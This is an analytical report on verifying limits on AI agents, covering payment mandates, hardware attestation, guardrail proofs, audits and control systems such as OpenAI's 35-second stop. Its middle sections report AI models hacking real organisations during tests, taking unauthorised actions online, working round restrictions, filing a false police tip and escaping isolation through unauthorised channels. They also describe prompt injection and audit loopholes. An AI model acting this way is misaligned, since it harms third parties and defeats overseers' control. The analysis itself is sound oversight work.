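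Google offers AP2 and also "agentic checkout", which AP2's documentation describes as separate from the protocol and which buys things directly on a store's website at the user's direction. A merchant that can't tell which visitors are agents can't require mandates only from agents, and requiring them from everyone would drive away human customers. Visa's scheme helps approved agents identify themselves, but a visitor without a signature could be a person, an unapproved agent or an approved agent whose vendor hasn't adopted the scheme.

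EMVCo may develop a marker to show banks when an agent took part in a payment. Somebody would still have to set the marker, and a vendor might prefer not to if banks decline marked payments more often.

For now, the best protection for such a user is probably a virtual card with a low limit, which many banks and card companies offer. If she gives the browser a card number that stops working after $200, her bank enforces that total whether or not the merchant supports AP2. She can also cancel the card without freezing her main account. But the limit doesn't stop the agent from buying gift vouchers instead of trainers, and it only works if the agent has no access to her other cards.

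### Why a payment limit is easier to sell

A payment is a discrete event with an amount, a payee and a time, and software can check each of these against a limit. Most of an office agent's work is much less clearly defined, so it is harder to check this way.

A bank or network also has to approve each payment before the merchant gets paid, so a refusal is effective whatever the agent tries next. An agent's email to a customer goes through no comparable check. A company could build similar checks into its own systems, as with the shop's refund program, but it would have to do this for each kind of action.

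The gatekeeper also changes the economics of certification. The model by Zhang and colleagues depends on how many customers understand a certificate, but here the merchant's software checks the mandate. Anyone can also test a verifier easily by sending it a $201 order under a $200 mandate, and repeat the test every day. Mittal proposes tests that anyone can rerun, and spending mandates fit that proposal better than most limits do.

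Card rules already say who bears many kinds of loss. American law caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, and networks have long had procedures for deciding whether the merchant or the bank pays the rest. This gives companies a reason to buy better evidence of what customers authorised. Suppose a merchant loses 100 disputes a year, each over a $150 purchase that an agent made and the customer says she never authorised. If signed mandates let the merchant win 60 of them, it saves $9,000 a year, even if the mandates attract no extra customers.

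That saving may come partly at customers' expense. Some of the 60 will be people who tried to get out of a purchase they regretted, but others may have had a hijacked agent that stayed within its mandate. The new schemes don't settle whether such a purchase counts as authorised. AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but leaves the decision to the card networks, and Verifiable Intent puts dispute resolution outside its scope. A customer who signs a mandate therefore gets a firm limit on her loss but may find it harder to recover losses below that limit.

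PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. Enforceable limits might persuade some of those unwilling to let an agent pay, though a clear promise of refunds when an agent is tricked could well persuade more.

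## Hardware attestation: proving which software is running

A certificate covers one configuration, and a remote buyer can't see whether the vendor still runs it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* notes that even if a cloud AI service used only open-source software, its users would have no widely available way to confirm that the server runs an unmodified version. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip sign a statement of which software it has loaded. This is good at exposing a swapped program, but it can't show what a model will do.

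### How the check works

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The hardware also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the server's administrators can't read or alter what is inside. The shop with the refund agent could check the program that enforces its $100 cap in four steps:

1. The certifier examines the program and publishes its hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing the cap from $100 to $1,000 would produce a completely different hash.
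2. When the vendor starts the program, the chip computes the hash of what it loads.
3. The shop's software sends a random number. The chip returns that number with the hash, signed with a secret key that the hardware protects. The random number stops the vendor from replaying an old answer.
4. The shop's software checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it sends no refund requests.

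The shop can repeat this check every time it connects, so it would notice a change to the attested software at the next connection rather than at a quarterly retest like AIUC-1's. Buyers could also tell when a certificate had lapsed under Feng and colleagues' renewal rule.

Correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash just as removing the cap does, so a vendor that updates its software every week would keep failing the check. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible arrangement, in which a trusted authority publishes a list of hashes for software that has some desired property, and the buyer accepts any version on the list. This is practical, but someone has to examine each new version before adding it and remove old ones when flaws are found.

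### Attestable audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mechanism to tie a test result to the model tested. A vendor may not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to reveal its test questions. In this design, both send their material encrypted to an enclave.

The vendor can first have an enclave compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, and sign a record of the hashes of the original and compressed versions. An enclave then runs the auditor's test and publishes the result in a public log, with a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

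When the model is deployed, another enclave downloads these records and hashes the model that the vendor supplies. If the hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down. Each answer to a customer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. This process would also catch a vendor that deployed the wrong version by mistake.

The design requires the auditor to supply the questions for each attempt, so the auditor can count the attempts and change the questions between them.

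Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. Producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of using an ordinary processor (CPU) without the enclave, relative to the GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the rest of the increase came from running without a GPU.

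Newer hardware has largely removed that objection. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs with the protection switched on. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a 1–3% loss on a newer generation, with models spread over up to eight GPUs. However, they found losses of 30–40% with untuned standard software. They work for a company in this business, and they measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

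The compression step is a more lasting weakness. The design allows a vendor to have the compressed model audited and then serve the full one. The signed records prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both would resist the same fraudster. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version on a GPU, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could read at once. A buyer should insist that the model in service has the same hash as the audited one.

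The benchmarks also didn't measure autonomy. The enclave can run any test the auditor supplies, so it could run thousands of attempts to persuade the agent to give a $140 refund, but nobody tried this in the prototype.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies and blocks those that break a rule. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attest the guardrail while keeping the agent private. The enclave first loads and hashes an open-source wrapper that contains the guardrail. The wrapper then loads the developer's agent, whose secret prompts don't affect the hash, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the guardrail. For each reply, the chip signs the wrapper's hash together with a hash of the user's message and the reply.

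The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. They then altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check caught every change. The enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25–38% slower, and each signature took about a tenth of a second. The server cost about $138 a month, 18.5 times as much as a basic one at $7.50.

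The proof is only as valuable as the guardrail. Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content. A valid proof would still accompany the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail in private to find wording that gets past it. The researchers acknowledge these limits and warn developers not to advertise the result as "proof-of-safety".

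The prototype's proof was weaker still because Llama Guard ran on an outside company's servers, not in the enclave. The proof showed that the wrapper had consulted that company's service, but users still had to trust the company to run the model it named. The Telegram version also left the user's message out of the signed data. A developer could have asked his agent a harmless question, obtained a signed "yes", and shown it to someone who had asked whether to invest her savings. The full design prevents this by including the message.

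### Why outside limits suit attestation best

When a separate program enforces the cap, a matching hash means that whatever the certifier established by reading the program applies to every request it handles, including kinds nobody tested. But if the cap is only an instruction to the model, matching hashes show only that the tests were run on this model and instruction, and a new attack could still succeed.

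An outside limit also has a commercial advantage, because the vendor can upgrade the model without changing the hash of the program that enforces the limit. The limit's certificate stays valid, although any claims about the model need new tests. Many vendors also rent their models from a developer such as OpenAI, so they can't put the weights in an enclave. Jin and colleagues' agent used GPT-5.1 in this way.

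Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a permission filter of this kind, called Omega (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). They point out that the protected chips "cannot directly control agent behavior", so separate software has to do it. Omega checks each request from an agent to a tool or another agent. Its rules can restrict which tools the agent uses, with what inputs and how many times, or require the user's approval. In one test, a hidden message told a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a rule allowing only one purchase blocked the second.

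Such attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without the filter, depending on the type, and none succeeded with it. Each check took about 40 milliseconds. The same team designed the attacks and the rules, so this is good evidence that the filter enforces its rules but weak evidence that a customer would write the right ones. The prototype also lacked the planned hardware barrier between the agents and the filter. For one type of attack, in which a hidden message inflated a bank transfer, Omega relied on the user to refuse the request. That is a poor defence if the user behaves like the Claude Code testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

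Omega also shows that a limit may be a poor guide to the quality of an agent's work. One model chose the correct action in 99% of tasks normally, but in only 81% when under attack with the filter on.

Attestation also covers only the copy inside the enclave. The vendor could run a second copy elsewhere with no filter. The shop can stop that copy from issuing refunds if its payment system requires each refund order to be signed with a key that never leaves the attested enclave. The second copy could still email customers and promise them anything, because sending an email doesn't require that key.

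Whoever runs the server can block messages to the enclave, including an order to stop the agent. It is safer for the payment system to require fresh permission from the shop every minute, much like a short-lived mandate, so that refunds stop if the permission messages stop arriving.

### Apple's public log

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation in a consumer product. When an iPhone needs a larger AI model than it can run, it encrypts the request so that the only servers able to read it are those that have proved their software matches an entry in a public log. Apple can't remove entries from this log without detection. It publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update comes out, and pays researchers who find important flaws.

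Apple's promise concerns privacy, not what an agent may do, but a vendor could use the same method for a cap on the refunds an agent can issue. The method's best feature is that the phone does the checking, so its owner is protected without knowing that the log exists. The delay in publication is less satisfactory, because researchers might not see a bad version until it had handled requests for three months.

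In June 2026, Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so one vendor's failure shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple was still phasing in the full protections over the summer.

### Who still has to be trusted

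Attestation means that the shop no longer has to take the vendor's word for what is running. It has to rely on four other parties instead:

- The chip maker must keep the signing keys secret and build chips that hash software correctly.
- The data-centre operator must prevent anyone from tampering with the machines.
- The auditor must be good enough to find the flaws in the software before approving it.
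- The publisher of the hash must list the version that the auditor examined, and withdraw it if it proves faulty.

One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon, for example, both designs Nitro Enclaves and runs the data centres.

Auditing these systems is difficult. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe, in an enclave-based AI service that Meta built for WhatsApp. Meta fixed them all before launch, according to CyberInsider. Trail of Bits' first lesson is never to trust data that the chip hasn't hashed. If the refund program reads its cap from a separate, unhashed settings file, the vendor could raise the cap to $1,000 without changing the program's hash. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports another problem,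 that a check used by real services could confirm the right software while the user was connected to the wrong machine.

Researchers with physical access to servers have also defeated the protection in Intel's and AMD's chips. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because the technology was not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

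That answer is reasonable for a company that wants protection from remote hackers, but much less reassuring for the shop, which wants protection from its own vendor. If the vendor keeps the servers in its own building, the party with the most to gain from cheating also has physical access. An attested agent is therefore worth more when an independent cloud company hosts it. Apple does plan for physical attacks. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre.

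### Receipts for sale

Companies have begun to sell attestation for agents. In June 2026, OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing software, announced a platform that issues a signed receipt for each of an agent's actions. It also developed TRACE with Intel, AMD, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. TRACE is an open format for recording which software an agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. The Linux Foundation took over TRACE in August, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* (2026). Developers had downloaded it nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but downloads are free and often automated, so they don't show that buyers will pay for the receipts.

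A common format would let a shop compare vendors and keep its records if it changed cloud companies. But a valid receipt doesn't mean that the cap is sensible, so the shop still has to read the policy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". That holds only for actions that pass through the attested software. If an employee gives the agent a password to the payment website and it makes refunds there directly, the receipts will be genuine but won't include those refunds.

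## Audits of frontier developers, and limits that failed in 2026

Attestation doesn't show how a model will behave. If a model tends to work around obstacles, every agent built on it may do the same, so auditing its developer once could help thousands of buyers. A $1 million audit covering a model that 10,000 vendors use would cost $100 per vendor.

Outsiders can now learn a fair amount about a developer that cooperates, but they can't yet rule out that it is hiding something. In 2026, several limits also failed at the developers, which know more about controlling models than almost any shop or certifier.

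### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

A level describes how sure the auditor can be of its conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. Buyers could easily misread a high number on a sales page, as they could with an autonomy level.

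| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
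| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, all relevant decisions, and continuous monitoring data | Extremely sophisticated deception and tampered chips | Possibly early 2027 |
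| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus buildings at short notice and logs that reveal tampering | Completely new ways to evade checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs and dates are loose estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust. Suppose a developer states that its models cannot reach the internet during training. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and largely accepts the company's word that staff follow it. At AAL-2, the auditor checks a sample of training logs and asks engineers what they do. This would expose carelessness, but a company that wanted to deceive the auditor could still keep a training run out of the sample.

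At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company might cheat. Several teams work independently, inspect buildings without warning, take some chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. The auditors also need accurate accounts of computing power. If a developer has 100,000 chips and its records account for 97% of their working time, the missing 3% equals 3,000 chips running continuously, which could run many hidden agents.

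Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those within three months of the best. In January, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Even on their hopeful timetable, late 2027 is the earliest that any developer could prove its claims to somebody who suspected it of lying.

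An audit's conclusions would also come with conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse when these changed. This resembles Feng and colleagues' renewal rule. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor. At lower levels the developer could pay, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues concede that this isn't enough to make an auditor independent, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

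The paper's contributors include staff of METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, so they know how such checks work in practice, but their employers stand to gain if demand for checks grows. Developers don't have to buy an audit of this depth yet, because California's new laws on auditors leave the decision to them.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the first of the two reviews, drew on non-public material and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one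 that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Getting a report changed is a useful result of an audit, and publishing both versions lets readers see what METR had objected to.

The second review, which METR published on 20 October, is more relevant to limits on agents. It concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give models the right aims. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

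METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument in the episode for giving auditors inside access, because a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

Safety that depends on limited capability doesn't last. If a certifier judged the refund agent safe mainly because its model wasn't capable enough to find the payment system's password, the next model might find it, even if the vendor changed nothing else.

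More capable models are also arriving sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), the AI commentator thezvi reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a safety margin that once lasted a year would last six months. Trust will have to rest on safeguards instead of limited capability, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

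The public text of the November assessment omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, so readers have less evidence than METR did. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Every published audit should include a statement like this, because it takes almost no effort to add and lets a buyer know whether the public evidence is enough to support the verdict.

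### Tests that reached real computers

Anthropic had disclosed several failures before METR published its October review. The first happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which developers use to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to find a hidden piece of information. For these tests, Anthropic removes the safeguards against hacking that its public models have.

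On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into the working systems of three organisations, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment run by an outside company, Irregular, had left them connected.

Anthropic identified the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to TechSpot, the incidents involved six of those runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In most of the other runs, the model may never have come across a real system that it could mistake for its target, so the failure rate could be far higher among the runs in which it did.

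Two protections failed in these tests. The first was outside enforcement, because the network had a route to the internet when it should have had none. The second was the models' own judgment. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they didn't try to hide what they had done. Anthropic most wanted a model to recognise a real target and stop without being told. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company as saying that this happened only in the most recent case.

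Anthropic was slow to accept that both had failed. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that the company told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this. By September it admitted both a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned". The distinction matters to buyers because fixing one network's settings doesn't change how the model behaves in other products built on it.

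In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the model more clearly failed to comply. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, again without the usual safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers were relying on the model to stay within its task, so the failure can't be blamed on a missing barrier.

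On 9 October, Anthropic reported a wider group of unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The actions occurred both in evaluations and during the company's everyday use of its models. In most cases, the model worked round a restriction instead of stopping, so both the restriction and the model's tendency to obey it were weak.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the shop took two months to notice that its agent was making one bad $100 refund an hour, it would lose about $146,000.

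Anthropic described the overall impact of the October cases as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a good remedy because it doesn't depend on better behaviour from the model. For the earlier hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information with METR, which few auditors of any product can expect.

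### When the model attacks the barrier

Anthropic's hacking incidents happened where a barrier was missing, but in July AI agents at OpenAI got through a barrier that was in place, which is more worrying for anyone who sells outside limits. The agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests and were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, they exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, set up unauthorised communication channels and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

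California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

A refund cap enforced by a separate program holds only if the model can't alter that program, steal its password or find another route to the money. A capable model may look for such a route simply because the cap prevents it from finishing its task. Certifiers should therefore have both the strongest available models and people posing as customers try to get past the cap.

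OpenAI now similarly trains its frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A shop's refund program should be easier to defend than a research cluster, because the program is small and has to accept only one kind of request. The danger grows if the vendor also lets the agent write code or manage the shop's computers.

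### Thirty-five seconds from the order

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This claim concerns revocability and, unlike AIUC-1's optional stop control, includes a time limit.

The system, Control Room, gives each research job an identification number, which the job must send with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if somebody has ordered the job to stop. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that stop orders take effect after a delay because the system stores recent permissions for a short time to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. A merchant that relies on an old status check can likewise accept a spending mandate that has been cancelled.

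The design's two strengths are that it doesn't need the cooperation of the model or the researcher's code, and that it fails safely. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop producing output for research jobs until it is working again.

But the 35 seconds begin when the order to stop arrives, and the longer delay may come before that. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a September incident in which an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

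At 20 refunds a minute, the shop's agent could pay out about $1,200 in 35 seconds and $300,000 in two and a half hours. Control Room might have shortened the delay in September if the monitor had sent the order automatically, but it couldn't have resolved a disagreement among staff about whether to send one.

OpenAI hasn't published any independent test of the system. An outsider who wanted to verify the claim would need several things:

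- **Surprise drills.** The outsider should choose the jobs and the moment, including busy periods, and record the slowest stop as well as the average. Even 300 drills without a late stop would leave room for a failure rate of about 1%.
- **A complete list of running models.** Control Room can't stop a model that runs outside it. OpenAI searches for such cases itself, but an outsider would have to compare the list with the company's chips and their use.
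- **A check on what continues afterwards.** CIOL notes that the underlying process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, stopping the agent's output may not stop the copying.
- **Attempts to disable the system.** The outsider should switch Control Room off to confirm that everything stops, and have a capable model try to tamper with it.
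- **Times for the whole sequence.** For real incidents, the outsider needs to know when the problem began, when a monitor noticed it, when somebody gave the order and when the output stopped.

An auditor with AAL-2 access could probably do the drills. Proving that the list of running models is complete is much harder, because the auditor must rule out hidden computing, which requires at least AAL-3. Control Room also requires each research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, but this adds less assurance than it would in aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases of that standard as an aspiration.

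OpenAI has signed agreements giving four outside evaluators, including METR, access to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR could find out how long the monitors take to detect a problem, a delay that OpenAI's 35-second figure omits. ITPro mentions no plan to test that figure.

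Even a verified figure would apply only to OpenAI's research computers. The company says it can also withdraw models from customers quickly, but Diario TI points out that it doesn't say how long this takes. A shop whose agent runs on one of these models would do better to rely on short-lived permissions in its own payment system, which expire even if OpenAI does nothing.

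## Do buyers reward limits? Label experiments and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

A product whose limits pass every check can still attract too few customers, as Mercedes learned with Drive Pilot. Experiments show that labels can make people trust AI more and that shoppers will pay extra for some kinds of security, but these experiments didn't test limits on what an agent may do alone. In 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop two such limits from its contract terms, and excluded the company when it refused.

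### What a label does to trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of a representative sample of 302. Respondents said that a certification label would make them trust an AI system more and be more willing to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees indicated that a label could ease worries about privacy but would do less for worries about how well the system works. This is less encouraging for sellers of limits, because whether a refund cap holds depends on how well the system works.

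Other results are mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that a trust seal generally made no difference unless participants trusted the institution that issued it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which summarises this research, gives one explanation: labels help most with moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very good or very bad ones. Buyers can reasonably rely on their trust in the issuer, but it can mislead them, as it did with TRUSTe's seal.

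Calling an AI system "trustworthy" can change impressions of it even without a certificate, so a careless vendor could benefit from the word too. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) reports an experiment in which 478 people read guidelines for car AI that used one of those two words. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use, but it didn't significantly change how people judged three specific driving scenarios.

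*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that trust ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. The experiment had 2,610 participants and used a sycophantic AI system, which told people what they wanted to hear. Participants saw either no label, a notice that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

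The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations. Someone who saw it would report less trust than someone who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The longer warning lowered trust by 0.16 standard deviations. But neither warning did much to reduce the influence of the system's advice. People may think harder about buying an agent than about following advice in a chat, so a label could matter more at the point of sale. Still, a study that finds only higher trust ratings is weak evidence that a certificate will increase sales.

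### Paying for safer devices

Studies of security labels on internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, come closer to measuring sales. Johnson and colleagues (2020) asked British consumers to make hypothetical choices between products, without spending any money. People were more likely to choose a device with a security label, and for two of the labels tested they would pay as much for security as for extra features.

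In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial reason to answer honestly. The participants were still willing to pay a significant premium for better security and privacy practices. They placed the highest value on a device that stored their data in the cloud without identifying them, and the lowest on two-factor authentication, mainly because it was inconvenient.

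Agents that ask for approval have the same problem. A shop owner may like a refund cap that works unnoticed but resent an agent that interrupts her 30 times a day, even if the interruptions prevent more losses. A vendor would probably find it easier to charge for the cap.

Consumers can also distinguish good practices from bad ones when a label describes them concretely. In an earlier study by Emami-Naeini and colleagues, the 1,371 participants generally saw more risk in practices that were meant to look riskier, such as selling data to other companies. But they only had to compare promises. A buyer of agents may see the same promise on two certificates, one from a careful certifier and one from a lax one, and these experiments give no evidence that she could tell which certifier was careful.

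### What business buyers require

There is little public evidence that businesses choose AI products for their verified limits, even though businesses have more money at stake than consumers and can employ experts to read an audit report. The claim that AIUC-1 speeds up sales comes from companies that sell the audit.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) reported a "limited demand signal" for certified AI after two years of work by an expert group. The group drew on interviews and discussions, not sales data, and some of its members worked for companies that sell AI assurance. But it identified a real obstacle, which is that certifiers won't invest until customers ask for certificates, and customers can't ask for them until they exist. The group wanted governments and other large buyers to create the demand.

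The US government already does this for security. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for clearance to support classified work, and in June 2025 its Claude models obtained the highest cloud-security authorisation for unclassified government data. The following month, the Department of Defense awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Vendors will submit to slow and intrusive checks if a large customer won't buy without them. However, these checks cover how secrets are protected, not what an agent may do alone.

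In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to provide for human oversight, but exempted national security systems. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. These policies are compatible because a government can restrict its own use of AI and still refuse to let vendors restrict it.

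### Two restrictions and a deadline

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security risk.

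In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended mainly for foreign saboteurs, or might use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

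Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government's lawyer later agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). But in early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws and ordered the company's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

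### What each side wanted

The Pentagon's spokesman said publicly in late February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But it objected to letting a company set limits on these uses, arguing that the law and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces use AI and that no supplier should have a veto.

The Pentagon also worried about emergencies. Emil Michael, its chief negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception. If so, the limit was badly designed, because a commander can't wait for a supplier's approval during a missile attack. Anthropic said it had proposed contract language that expressly disclaimed any role in operational decisions.

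Anthropic's case was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

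If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the restrictions would have had little effect on it at first, but they would have limited its ability to decide otherwise later. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon can revise that directive whenever it likes. To change the contract, it would have needed Anthropic's agreement, which made the clause valuable to Anthropic and unacceptable to Hegseth.

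### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
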